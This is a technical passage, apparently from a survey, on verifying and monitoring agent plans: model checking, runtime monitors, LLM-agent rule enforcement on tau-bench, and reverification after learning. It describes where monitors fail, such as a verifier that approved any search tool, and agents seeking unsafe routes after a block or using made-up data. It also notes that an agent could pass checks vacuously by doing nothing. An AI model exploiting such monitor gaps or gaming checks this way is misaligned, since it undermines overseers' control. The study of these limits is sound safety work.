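Gordon's experiments include a real case of vacuous satisfaction. To time the rechecking of randomly generated plans, Gordon needed plans that already satisfied their response properties, and got them by removing every action that could act as a trigger. This did no harm in a test of speed, but one of Gordon's fast procedures also rejects any learned change that adds a trigger. An agent that relied on that procedure alone could satisfy a response property forever by never doing anything that called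 for a response. Gordon suggests running a full check when new triggers are desirable.

### Vacuity checks

A vacuity check replaces part of a requirement to make the requirement stricter, then runs the model checker again. If the stricter version also passes, the replaced part did not affect the verdict.

Replacing ◇Report with "false" in □(Delete → ◇Report) gives □(Delete → false), which is equivalent to □¬Delete. The broken plan satisfies this new formula, so it passed the original check vacuously. The intact plan violates the new formula, and the counterexample begins Scan, Backup, Delete, so the owner can see a run in which the original requirement applies.

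Replacing Backup with "false" in the backup rule, ¬((¬Backup) U Delete), also gives □¬Delete, so one extra run of the checker covers both requirements.

A vacuous pass can be acceptable. If a requirement is about how to handle an error state, the owner may be glad that the plan never enters that state. An agent can also pass non-vacuously without being useful. For example, an agent that backs up and deletes one file, reports it and then idles forever passes both requirements non-vacuously, but fails □◇Report.

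Even □◇Report is only a rough measure of usefulness. If the plan had a move from Scan to Report, the agent could write reports forever without deleting anything and still satisfy the formula. A better requirement is that every old file eventually disappears, but then the model must represent the files and include an assumption about when deletions succeed. LTL can't express an aim like "clear as much space as possible", because that aim compares one plan with another and an LTL formula is true or false of a single behaviour.

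The reply from defenders of checking therefore holds for tasks with a definite outcome, provided that someone writes the outcome down. Planning has a practical advantage here because a planner can't start without a goal, whereas a model checker can run on a list of prohibitions alone.

### Checking beforehand or stopping the agent

A *runtime monitor* watches an agent's actions as they occur and can report or block a violation. It doesn't need a model of the agent's plan, so it can supervise an agent whose plan nobody has written down. It also responds to what the agent actually does, including actions a model would have missed. A model checker covers every behaviour in its model in advance, but it doesn't cover behaviour the model leaves out.

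The monitor's disadvantage is that it checks only the current run and intervenes just before a violation, when the agent may have done half the job. For example, a rule might forbid writing to the log while another program is using it. If the file-clearing agent reaches Report at such a moment and the monitor halts it, the agent will have deleted files without ever reporting them. A check before the run would have found this conflict, and the designer could have used the counterexample to repair the plan.

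Gordon warns that blocking an action gives no assurance that the rest of the plan is good. Checking the plan and the monitor together can give some. If the monitor is a finite automaton, its product with the plan is itself a plan, which a model checker can test against □◇Report.

Suppose the file-clearing agent still has its original move from Scan to Delete, and a monitor halts it if it tries to delete before a backup. The product fails the test because in one behaviour the agent scans once and is then halted. Another monitor refuses the deletion and lets the agent choose again. The product still fails if the agent can keep choosing Delete forever, but it passes under the fairness assumption that the agent eventually chooses Backup.

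### Security automata and edit automata

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which requirements a monitor can enforce, and introduced *security automata* to express them. A security automaton reads each action before the program performs it. If the automaton has a move for that action, it makes the move and the action goes ahead; otherwise, the monitor halts the program.

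The backup rule needs a security automaton with two states. In "waiting", it has moves for Scan, Report and Backup but none for Delete. Backup takes it to "backed up", where it has a move for every action.

Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor must stop every violating run after finitely many steps and never interfere with a permitted one. When it stops a run, no permitted continuation can exist, because otherwise the monitor would also stop a permitted run with the same beginning. Every violation therefore has a finite beginning that no continuation can correct, which is the definition of a safety property.

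Basin (2012) gives history-dependent access-control rules as examples of what these monitors can enforce, so the limit doesn't come from a lack of memory. But the argument depends on the monitor being able to prevent every event it watches. It can't stop time from passing, so halting the agent won't enforce "report within ten minutes", even though this is a safety property.

A monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce a rule that every deletion leads to a report. If the agent keeps retrying a deletion, the monitor can either let it continue, perhaps forever, or halt it and make a report impossible. A model checker can establish before the agent starts that this situation never arises, which is a substantial advantage when a plan must be useful as well as safe.

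Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can do more than halt a program. An *edit automaton* can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert actions of its own. When the file-clearing agent tries to delete too early, an edit automaton could insert a backup first. Weld and Etzioni's planner would have added the backup while planning.

Edit automata can also enforce some properties that are not safety properties. For the report requirement, the monitor could withhold deletions until the agent is about to report, then carry them out just before the report. If the agent never reports, nothing is deleted and the requirement holds. If it does report, the resulting sequence is the one the agent intended.

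This trick assumes that the agent can continue without the result of the withheld action. The file-clearing agent can't, because it must know whether a deletion worked before deciding whether to retry. The trick also allows vacuous success, since an agent that never reports ends up deleting nothing. To get the disk cleared whatever the agent does, the monitor would have to become a planner and choose the scans, backups and deletions itself.

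### The verifier-tax study

Experiments on language-model agents provide some evidence about how monitoring affects usefulness. In these agents, a language model chooses each action, usually a call to a *tool*, a program that looks up or changes something. The model typically chooses actions as it goes, so monitoring is easier to apply than checking the whole plan.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies and singles out one result as especially consequential. On a customer-service benchmark, a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The review concludes that an agent whose unsafe action is blocked will look for another unsafe route to the same goal, which is a stronger claim than the original study supports.

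That study, by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, used τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to read and change a company's records. The agent also has to follow written rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. There were 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Sah and colleagues compared three designs:

- In the baseline, the model's tool calls take effect immediately.
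- In Triad, the same model plays three roles: it plans, proposes an action and then verifies the proposal using general guidance.
- Triad-Safety works like Triad, but the verifier's instructions also include the company's rules.

They ran each design three times with two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, which made 2,970 runs in all. For n runs, they define the *safe success rate* as

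SSR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ).

Rᵢ is 1 if run i leaves the records in the correct final state, and 0 otherwise. Vᵢ is 1 if the agent breaks a rule at any point in the run, and 0 otherwise. A run counts only if the agent completes the task without breaking a rule.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, first in any way and then safely.

| Model and domain | Completed, baseline | Completed, Triad-Safety | Safely completed, baseline | Safely completed, Triad-Safety |
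|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one didn't lower it in any setting. These results don't show that enforcement reduces safe success, although Dantas and colleagues list that claim in their summary of the evidence. They rate its certainty as very low, partly because it rests on one study and one benchmark.

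The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, and it probably leaves out the model's most common violation there. Most of its violations consisted of using made-up information instead of obtaining it properly. The verifier could not easily stop this because it was instructed to approve any tool that only searched for data. Sah and colleagues also mention only three safety rejections for this model in retail when they discuss recovery.

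The verifier was a language model following a prompt, not a security automaton, and after three rejections in a row it let the next step go ahead. This happened in only 28 runs, and when Sah and colleagues recalculated the results as if the third rejection had ended the run, the outcome changed in just one.

Rejections did not greatly reduce task completion either. Agents completed 18.7% of tasks in runs with rejections but no tool errors, compared with 21.3% in runs with neither. The clearest drawback was the extra computation. The designs with a verifier needed 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls to the model and processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

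Sah and colleagues attribute the low safe success rate mainly to the agents' failure to find a permitted alternative after a rejection. They also propose an ordinary program that would reject any identifier the agent had not obtained from an earlier tool call. This rule is a safety property that depends on the history of the run, so a halting monitor could enforce it. The agent would still have to find another way to finish the task.

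### AgentSpec and Agent-C

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing monitoring rules. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. The monitor can stop the agent, ask the user for approval, have the model reconsider, or carry out a predefined action. A security automaton also stops the agent, while a predefined action resembles an insertion by an edit automaton.

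In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules eliminated hazardous outcomes in all ten categories of dangerous task. Without them, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category. With the rules, the robot's completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, so it completed about 7% fewer of them.

Wang and colleagues also report that AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of unsafe executions by a programming agent and achieved full compliance in the driving scenarios they tested. Checking the rules took milliseconds. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so these results are stronger evidence that AgentSpec can enforce known prohibitions than that it can anticipate new dangers.

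In one driving scenario, a car got stuck behind a stationary vehicle. Halting the car would not have helped it make progress, but AgentSpec's driving rules can also adjust settings such as the overtaking distance.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions. For each proposed tool call, Agent-C combines the rules, the calls so far and the new call into one logical formula. A solver checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After a set number of failed attempts, it records an error and takes no action.

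This test enforces the safety part of each rule, in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because it rejects a call exactly when no continuation could satisfy the rule. Agent-C's rules can also require a later action, such as closing a file after opening it. If the agent tries to finish without taking a required action, Agent-C marks the run as ending in error, but it can't guarantee that the agent will take it.

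The choice of rule affects how useful a plan is. A "Before" rule, for example, requires one action to precede another only if the later action occurs, while a "Seq" rule requires both actions to occur, in order. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every "Before" rule vacuously but violates every "Seq" rule.

Kamath and colleagues also used τ-bench. They define utility as the percentage of tasks that an agent completes while following the rules, so it measures the same kind of thing as the safe success rate. They tested AgentSpec only on the Qwen models.

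| Model and domain | No enforcement | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5 | 37.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5 | – | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0 | – | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0 | – | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0 | – | 42.8 |

Every result in the table is higher with enforcement than without it. The gains are much larger for Qwen3-32B, which broke the rules in more than 60% of runs without enforcement. Agent-C also achieved 100% compliance in every test, as its design guarantees for the rules it encodes. However, enforcement made tasks with Qwen3-32B take 44% longer on average.

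These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Sah and colleagues, who used different models and a different test for violations. But they show that monitoring doesn't necessarily lead to a low safe success rate on this benchmark.

More recent models still have trouble completing tasks by the permitted route. *From Evidence to Action* (October 2026) presents a benchmark in which an agent must establish all the required evidence before taking a consequential action. The best of ten configurations, which used Claude-5, succeeded in 67.2% of cases overall. It succeeded in 97.7% of cases in the part that scored only its decision, but in only 60% to 66% in the parts that also scored its conduct. The benchmark didn't test enforcement, so it doesn't show how much a monitor would help.

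### Single actions and whole plans

The evidence that monitoring single actions makes agents less useful is weak. Agent-C raised the rate of safe completion, the verifiers in the verifier-tax study didn't lower it, and AgentSpec's household rules reduced the completion of safe tasks by only about four percentage points.

The evidence is better that rejecting bad actions isn't enough to make a weak agent complete its tasks safely. Schneider's theorem gives a reason to expect this, because completion is a liveness property and a halting monitor enforces only safety properties. Agent-C had better results with a method that also generates a replacement for the rejected call. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, utility was 42.1% when Agent-C could back up within a call and revise it, and 36.5% when it had to start the call again. Compliance was 100% either way, so the method of finding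 an alternative affected utility even with the same rules and model.

These experiments are not evidence for or against checking whole plans, because nobody checked a complete plan before any of the agents acted. Such a check could have required the plan to complete the task, which would have exposed a plan that was safe only because it left the customer's request unanswered. But it would also have needed a model of how the customer and the company's records might respond.

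## Whether checking can keep up with large plans and learning agents

An exhaustive check can take too long to be useful. The plan may have too many states to search, or a learning agent may keep changing it, so each verdict applies to a plan the agent no longer follows.

### State explosion

The two rovers on the distant planet have plans with two states each, and the lander's plan has three, so their joint plan has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states. If each of the three machines had 45 states, the joint plan would have 45³ = 91,125, and with ten such machines it would have about 3.4 × 10¹⁶. Researchers call this exponential growth *state explosion*. It also affects single agents, because a state is usually a combination of variable values. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion.

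Checking time grows only linearly with the size of the plan, but for several agents the relevant size is that of their joint plan. A checker that builds the joint plan as it searches never generates unreachable states, which helps if the agents' plans rule out most combinations of states. It is hard to know in advance how many they rule out.

### Ways to search less

Symbolic model checking, the method behind the planner MBP, can describe a huge set of states with a short formula. Given 400 yes-or-no variables, the formula "the first variable is true" describes more than 10¹²⁰ states. The checker starts with a formula for the initial states, expands it to cover the states reachable in one more step, and repeats this until the set stops growing. It usually stores the formulas as *binary decision diagrams*, graphs that test one variable at a time and store identical parts only once. Gordon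 cites a system with 10¹²⁰ states that researchers checked in 1994. Memory use is hard to predict, however, because a diagram's size depends on the order in which it tests the variables. For some functions, such as multiplication, the size grows exponentially whatever the order.

Bounded model checking looks only for violations within k steps. It writes the search as one formula and passes it to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a Boolean formula true. For an invariance property, the formula is

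Init(s₀) ∧ Move(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Move(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ)).

Any solution to the formula is a counterexample. For a liveness property, the formula also requires the last state to equal an earlier one, so the solution is a stem followed by a loop. If there is no solution, the plan could still fail after more than k steps. A large enough k would show whether an invariance property holds, because the shortest path to a bad state never visits the same state twice, but that k may be almost as large as the number of states.

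The order of independent steps often makes no difference, so *partial-order reduction* checks only some of the possible orders. The three ten-step processes from the introduction have 1,331 joint states. If their steps don't affect one another or the property, the checker can follow a single order and visit only 31 states. The checker has to establish that the steps are independent, so the method saves little when agents constantly react to each other. It also can't handle most formulas that use "next", because skipping some orders changes which step comes next. It doesn't help with Gordon's machines, which all act at every time step and so have no alternative orders to skip.

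Another approach is *abstraction*, which merges similar states. Suppose the owner of the file-clearing agent merges Delete 1, Delete 2 and Delete 3 into a single Delete state. The merged plan allows every behaviour of the original and some extra ones, such as retrying forever. It passes the check for early deletions, so the original plan must pass too. But it fails the check that every deletion leads to a report, and the counterexample is an endless retry. The checker traces this retry through the original plan and finds that the counterexample is false, because the agent can't make a fourth attempt. It then splits the merged state and tries again, which is called *refinement*. In the worst case, refinement continues until the model is as large as the original.

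Compositional reasoning checks each agent separately, using an assumption about the others in place of their full plans. If a four-state automaton can express each assumption, three agents with 45 states each need three products of 180 states instead of one with 91,125. However, someone has to find suitable assumptions and prove that the other agents satisfy them. Circular arguments can also be unsound for liveness properties. Suppose each of two rovers will eventually move if the other does. Both plans pass their separate checks, but the rovers may wait for each other forever.

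### A drone policy with 221,184 combinations

Dinh and Holvoet, in *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, compared five model checkers on software that had run on a real drone. The drone inspects pylons, and its policy is a reactive plan that chooses among 17 actions according to 16 variables, such as the state of its battery and radio link. These variables can take 221,184 combinations of values. The checkers tested four requirements, namely that the drone land only at approved sites, never fly without permission, notify its operator of problems, and eventually finish the inspection. Each checker had 20 minutes per requirement.

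| Checker | Method | Result once all assumptions were included |
|---|---|---|
| ProB, Spin and TLC | one state at a time | verified none of the requirements |
| Alloy | bounded, up to 50 steps | found no violation, in 1.0 to 4.0 seconds each |
| NuSMV | symbolic | verified all four, in 0.02 to 0.6 seconds each |

Dinh and Holvoet blame state explosion for the three failures. In their model the environment can change any variable at any step, which allows about 49 billion possible transitions between states before they add assumptions. A checker that handles states one at a time has to follow each transition individually, whereas NuSMV can represent an unrestricted environment by leaving out constraints on how its variables change.

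However, the number of states can't be the whole explanation, because Spin also failed to verify two of three requirements for a simplified policy with only 64 combinations. Dinh and Holvoet wrote their assumptions about the environment into the LTL formula for Spin, which probably contributed to the failure because the automaton for a formula can grow exponentially with the formula's length.

NuSMV's result is stronger than Alloy's because Alloy's check would miss any violation that needs more than 50 steps. Dinh and Holvoet warn against generalising from one case, but their results show that a policy of this size can be feasible to check with one method and infeasible with another, and that symbolic checking can be fast enough to repeat often.

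### Gordon's cycle of learning and reverification

A verdict applies only to the plan that the checker examined. Gordon illustrates the danger of untested changes with a 1991 power shortage in New York. By Gordon's account, AT&T tried to help by putting its own generators on the local grid. This overloaded the grid, AT&T lost power, and the resulting failures in its telephone network halted air travel nationwide. People made that change, but Gordon expected software agents to make more such changes.

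In Gordon's framework, before the agents go into service, a designer or an evolutionary program produces their plans, a model checker tests them, and someone repairs any that fail. In service, an agent makes one small change to its plan at a time, and *reverification* checks the result. If the check fails, the agent can undo the change and try another, or use the counterexample to repair the plan. This cycle repeats for as long as the agents operate.

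When several agents share one joint plan, the agent with the most computing power, such as the lander, makes the changes, checks them and sends out copies. When each agent has its own plan, the agents take turns learning, and the lander has to update the joint plan before checking it. The other agents may be waiting for the result, so Gordon looked for changes that need no reverification and for faster ways to check the rest.

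### Changes that can't break a requirement

In Gordon's automata, each transition has a condition that specifies which actions trigger it. For example, a transition might occur when the lander either transmits or pauses. A learning agent can make four basic changes:

- *delete* a transition
- *narrow* its condition, so that fewer actions trigger it
- *widen* its condition, so that more actions trigger it
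- *add* a new transition

If a plan already satisfies a requirement, deleting or narrowing transitions can't change that. Let S be the original plan, S′ the changed plan and P the requirement. Any behaviour of S′ starts in an initial state of S and uses only moves that S also allows, so it is a behaviour of S as well. The first check established that P permits every behaviour of S. Therefore

L(S′) ⊆ L(S) ⊆ L(P),

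and S′ satisfies P. The argument works for plans of any size and for every property, because a property is just a set of behaviours. If the lander's transmitter breaks, for instance, the lander can remove transmission from its permitted actions without another check.

Gordon admits that the result may seem surprising for response properties. Removing a transition between a trigger and its response does not leave the trigger unanswered, because it also removes every behaviour that used the transition, and the remaining behaviours already contained their responses.

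The proof covers infinite behaviours, so it requires every state to keep at least one outgoing transition. In the file-clearing plan with three attempts, Delete 3 can lead only to Report. If the agent deletes that transition, every remaining infinite behaviour still satisfies the report requirement, but the agent may reach Delete 3 and halt without reporting. Gordon rules this out by assuming that the learner keeps each plan *complete*, meaning that the plan specifies a next state whatever the other agents do. A dead end can't break a safety property, because the agent's behaviour before halting was the start of one that the original plan allowed.

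### Changes that need another check

Widening or adding a transition reverses the relationship, so that L(S) ⊆ L(S′). The new plan keeps every old behaviour and may have new ones that nobody has checked. Restoring the move from Scan to Delete in the repaired file-clearing agent lets it delete files before its first backup, which breaks a safety property. Adding a move from Delete 2 back to Delete 1 lets the agent loop forever without reporting, which breaks a response property.

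An agent can also combine two basic changes by moving a condition from one transition to another that starts from the same state. If the second transition already exists, or leads back to its starting state, the move makes no new action or state reachable. Any invariance property that held before therefore still holds, because it depends only on what is reachable and not on the order of events.

A response property may no longer hold after an agent changes its plan. Suppose that every action a must eventually be followed by action d, and that a takes the agent from state 2 to state 3, where it eventually performs d. If the agent changes its plan so that a leaves it in state 2, it can perform a forever without performing d.

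The table summarises the results for a single plan.

| Change | Invariance properties | Response properties |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or narrow a transition | preserved | preserved |
| Move a condition to an existing transition from the same state, or back to that state | preserved | need a check |
| Widen or add a transition | need a check | need a check |
| Move a condition to a new transition that leads to another state | need a check | need a check |

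### Agents that learn separately

Fewer of these guarantees hold when each agent changes its own plan. The joint plan has a transition only if some joint action satisfies every agent's condition for it. If no joint action does, widening one agent's condition may allow one to, which adds a transition to the joint plan.

Gordon's rovers show how this can break an invariance property. Suppose the lander changes its plan so that it keeps transmitting where it used to switch to receiving. In a single plan, this change would preserve every invariance property. But the intermediary rover may enter its delivering state at the same step at which the lander used to stop transmitting. After the change, the machines can reach a joint state that the requirement forbids, in which the intermediary must deliver and the lander may still transmit.

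Deleting and narrowing remain safe, and the agents can know this without forming the joint plan, which is the step where state explosion occurs. However, an agent limited to these changes can only remove options from its plan, so it can't learn to use a newly discovered action.

For the other changes, Gordon reuses the old joint plan. Three agents with 45 states each and 12 joint actions need a table of 1,093,500 entries, but changing one action in one state of one agent's plan affects at most 45² = 2,025 entries. A modified check then restarts from the affected joint states that the earlier search had reached, and initially follows only the changed action. Gordon argues that this check misses no new violation of invariance properties or properties about what must happen later, such as response properties. The argument doesn't cover properties about what must have happened earlier, such as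 "every deletion follows a backup". In the worst case, the change affects everything that comes later, and the restarted check takes as long as a full one.

### A test that doesn't search the plan

Gordon's fastest checks apply only when an agent widens an existing transition in a single plan or a shared joint plan. For an invariance property, it is enough to check that the newly permitted action isn't forbidden. For a response property, the test has two conditions:

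1. The new action must not be a trigger.
2. If every action already on the transition is a response, the new action must be one too.

These conditions are sufficient because any behaviour of the new plan can be turned into a behaviour of the old plan by replacing each new use of the action with an older action from the same transition. Every trigger in the resulting behaviour has a response. If the transition had an older action that isn't a response, we use that one as the replacement, so the responses occur at other steps and remain in the new behaviour. If every older action is a response, the new action is one too, so no response disappears. The new action also introduces no triggers, so the new behaviour satisfies the requirement.

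This argument doesn't work for an added transition, because there may be no older action that leads from the same state to the same next state. The new transition may also make previously unreachable parts of the plan reachable. The same problem arises when separate agents learn, since widening a transition in one agent's plan can add a transition to the joint plan.

### The half-billion-fold speed-up

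Gordon tested these checks on sets of three random automata with 25 or 45 states each and 12 joint actions. Each algorithm ran 30 times at each size, six times for each of five properties. In every run, the program formed the joint plan, widened a random transition, and checked the result. The table gives the average time in seconds, including any time spent forming or updating a product with the property automaton.

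| Property | Check | 25 states | 45 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | full | 96.6 | 2,870.8 |
| Response | restarted at the change | 94.7 | 2,423.6 |
| Response | tailored test | 0.000007 | 0.000006 |
| Invariance | full | 0.0235 | 0.205 |
| Invariance | restarted at the change | 0.000002 | 0.000003 |
| Invariance | tailored test | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |

For response properties at 45 states, the tailored test was about half a billion times as fast as the full check. Because the test examines only one transition, its running time doesn't grow with the size of the plan. Restarting the search at the change was much less effective for these properties, and its advantage over the full check was not statistically significant.

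The half-billion figure overstates the gain for an agent that needs only a yes or a no. The full check listed every error, an average of 12,553 at 45 states, and started a new inner search at each accepting state. The nested search of Courcoubetis and colleagues would need only about two passes through the product. Gordon's single pass for invariance properties took about 0.2 seconds, and forming the product for response properties took 0.7 seconds. A full check that gave only a verdict might therefore have taken one or two seconds. On that rough estimate, the tailored test would still be a few hundred thousand times as fast.

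The tailored test never approves a harmful change, but it rejects many harmless ones. For example, it raises a false alarm if the new action isn't a response but a response always follows later. False alarms made up 33% of its predictions for plans with 25 states and 50% for plans with 45. It rejected about 22 of the 30 changes at each size, so nearly half of its rejections were unnecessary at 25 states and about two-thirds at 45.

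Gordon replies that the test is fast enough for an agent to try a long series of changes in less time than a full check of one would take. This answers the objection if a different change would be just as useful, but not if the agent needs a new trigger, because the test always rejects new triggers. The agent must then run a search, but it still saves time on every change that the test approves.

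These results also cover only one change at a time. Gordon leaves open whether an agent that makes several changes together should check them one by one or run a full check at the end. The framework doesn't cover probabilities or time limits, such as a requirement to respond within ten steps.

### Later work on plans that change

Gordon found little earlier research on checking systems that change. In 1994 Oleg Sokolsky and Scott Smolka had published an incremental model checker for programs that people edit. It handled both added and deleted transitions, but only in a single transition system. Gordon says it performed well in practice, although its worst case was no better than a full check.

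One way to avoid repeated checks is to include the possible revisions in the model from the start. *Reasoning about Plan Revision in Agent Programs* (Alechina, 2012) does this for 3APL, a language in which programmers write an agent's beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. A 3APL program can also contain rules for revising a plan when a step fails. For example, if a robot can't move to the next room normally, a rule may replace that step with a slower but more reliable one. Alechina translates the whole program, including these rules, into a logical expression that describes exactly the program's possible executions, so a single proof covers every revision the rules allow.

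Alechina uses theorem proving, which is a harder problem than model checking but is better suited to infinite domains. The proof covers only revisions that a programmer anticipated. In Gordon's terms, the agent is choosing among behaviours already in the checked set.

Other agents work out their revisions while running. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) propose a design for agents whose actions stop working as expected, such as a Mars rover with a blocked route. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, the model on which 3APL is also based.) They assume the agent needs verifying again after such a change, and aim to find conditions under which it would not.

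Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, in *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, later built a working version. The agent records the outcome of each action. If an action fails too often, the agent writes a new description of its effects and uses a classical planner to find a patch. In one example, a robot on patrol tries to move from point 0 to point 1, but an obstacle keeps diverting it to point 3. The agent learns this and inserts a move from point 3 to point 1.

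In a test with five points, the planner repaired the plan in three of ten runs when each extra route had a 10% chance of being available, and in at least eight of ten when the chance was 40% or more. A run counted as a repair if the planner found a patch. Nobody reverified the patched plans, so the test provides no evidence that they were safe.

Such a patch adds behaviour, so Gordon's theorem about deletions doesn't apply. Stringer and colleagues note that a patch may have side effects that break a later step of the plan. They also report that AJPF, the model checker for their programming language, is typically very slow. An agent could use it during idle periods but perhaps not when it needs a patch quickly.

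Stringer and colleagues suggest verifying the original plan with each action replaced by any sequence of up to l unspecified actions. As in Alechina's approach, this would cover any sufficiently short patch in advance, which would save time after each change. But the first check would be much harder, because the checker would have to consider many outcomes that can't occur. They expect the number of states to become unwieldy, and programmers might also have to add emergency plans for impossible situations just to pass the check.

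Recent work on proofs also limits rechecking to what a change affects. *Learning to Formulate* (2026) describes an AI agent that designs hardware and software together, with verification after each step. The system keeps a graph of the definitions, assumptions and earlier proofs that each proof depends on. When something changes, it rechecks only the changed items and everything that depends on them.

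This reuse is provably sound if the graph has no cycles, the record of dependencies is complete, and the system rechecks every affected item. A missing dependency could leave an outdated proof in place. As in Gordon's experiments, how much work this saves depends on the change. Editing an assumption that every proof uses would require rechecking all the proofs.

### Learning in neural networks

A neural network computes its output from numerical weights, not from a list of transitions that can be edited, and a training step usually changes many weights at once. Each weight can influence the output for many inputs, so one step may remove some behaviours and add others. We therefore cannot infer L(S′) ⊆ L(S) from the type of change, the way Gordon does for a deleted transition.

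Reusing earlier verification results is also harder. In many networks, each neuron either passes on a positive input or outputs zero, and a verifier has to determine which it does across a range of inputs. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that even small changes to the weights can change which neurons output zero. After light retraining, many stored results may remain approximately valid, but after a change to the network's structure, perhaps none can be reused. An approximately valid bound is not enough for a proof, so the verifier has to confirm a stored bound before using it.

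*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports that earlier methods for verifying changed networks reuse information such as how a previous proof divided the problem into cases. This can save time without risking a wrong verdict if the verifier still checks each case. The paper's own method goes further by reusing *conflicts*, which are combinations that a solver has already ruled out. The paper gives conditions under which this is sound, but the network must stay the same while the requirement or the range of inputs varies.

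Even for a fixed network, reuse may save little. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, study image classifiers that must keep the same answer when someone alters a few pixels. Once a verifier has proved that every value in some region of an intermediate layer leads to the right answer, it can stop early whenever a new query falls inside that region. If a fraction ρ of queries does so after layer k of a network with L layers, the speed-up is at most

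1 / (1 − ρ(L − k)/L),

before subtracting the cost of creating and searching the stored regions. With seven layers and regions stored after the second, the limit is 3.5 if every query matches, but only about 1.17 if a fifth of them do.

Das and colleagues found that the proportion of matches varies widely between networks and training methods, and that reuse sometimes slows verification. Their improved method was 1.13 times as fast, on average, as an earlier method of reuse. Each experiment involved related queries about a single network, so the results don't measure reverification after learning. They suggest that Gordon's very large speed-ups came from the structure of automata and shouldn't be expected for networks.

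The closest counterpart to Gordon's safe changes is verifying a whole region of weights before learning begins. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025) compute a connected region where every setting of the weights meets a specification. If a training step would leave the region, their method moves the weights back into it. The guarantee holds regardless of the data or training algorithm, just as deleting a transition is safe regardless of why the agent does it.

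*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies this approach to agents that learn by trial and error. Its specification lists which actions are unsafe in which states, so it resembles an invariance property and doesn't require the agent to finish its task. Its method for calculating the network's possible outputs is less precise for deeper networks, which limits the size of the region it can certify. The best weights for a new task may lie outside that region, and then the agent can't learn them without a new proof.

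*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) presents a way to prove that a retrained network differs from a trusted one only by a permitted kind of change, such as a small change or one that affects few weights. An auditor can verify the proof without seeing the weights. But the proof does not cover the network's behaviour, so a permitted change could still make the network unsafe.

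Gordon's theorem applies fully if the network only chooses among the actions that a verified automaton permits. The original check already covers every way of making that choice. Retraining the network can change which permitted behaviours occur but can't add new ones, so no reverification is necessary.

This arrangement requires a runtime monitor that blocks every other action. In every state, the automaton must also allow at least one action that the agent can carry out. If the original verdict relied on a fairness assumption, such as the agent eventually choosing Backup, retraining may make that assumption false.

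## Whether the model matches the agent and its world

A model checker proves properties of a model, so a verified agent can still cause harm if the model doesn't match the world. Suppose the file-clearing agent's tape drive reports a successful backup when it has written nothing. The agent then deletes files that have no copy, even though its plan passed every check. Sceptics conclude from such cases that no proof can establish that an agent is safe.

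### Fetzer's argument

The best-known version of the objection comes from the philosopher James Fetzer. C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, had written that anyone could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, replied that this confuses algorithms with running programs. We can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical cause whose physical effects we can learn only from experience, which never gives the certainty of a proof. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance.

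The article caused an uproar. Ten computer scientists called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter of protest, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They objected that Fetzer had cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware.

In a reply printed with the letter, Fetzer pointed to Hoare and denied having said that verification was useless. Absolute verification, which is conclusive, applies only to abstract objects, so physical systems can have only relative verification, which isn't conclusive. Fetzer also mentioned cruise missiles that reprogram themselves in flight and whose programs would therefore need verifying as they change. Gordon later took up the same problem for learning agents.

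Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a short refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is always true, the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim as worded, but such a specification rules out nothing, and the owner of the disk needs one that the machine could violate.

The logician Jon Barwise argues in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that a theorem about a model applies to the real thing to the extent that the two match. Usually nobody can prove that they match, so we need evidence, such as a record of successful predictions. All applied mathematics depends on such evidence, and we don't give up on physics because of it. Barwise thinks we are better placed with computers than with most things we model, because people built them and know how they work.

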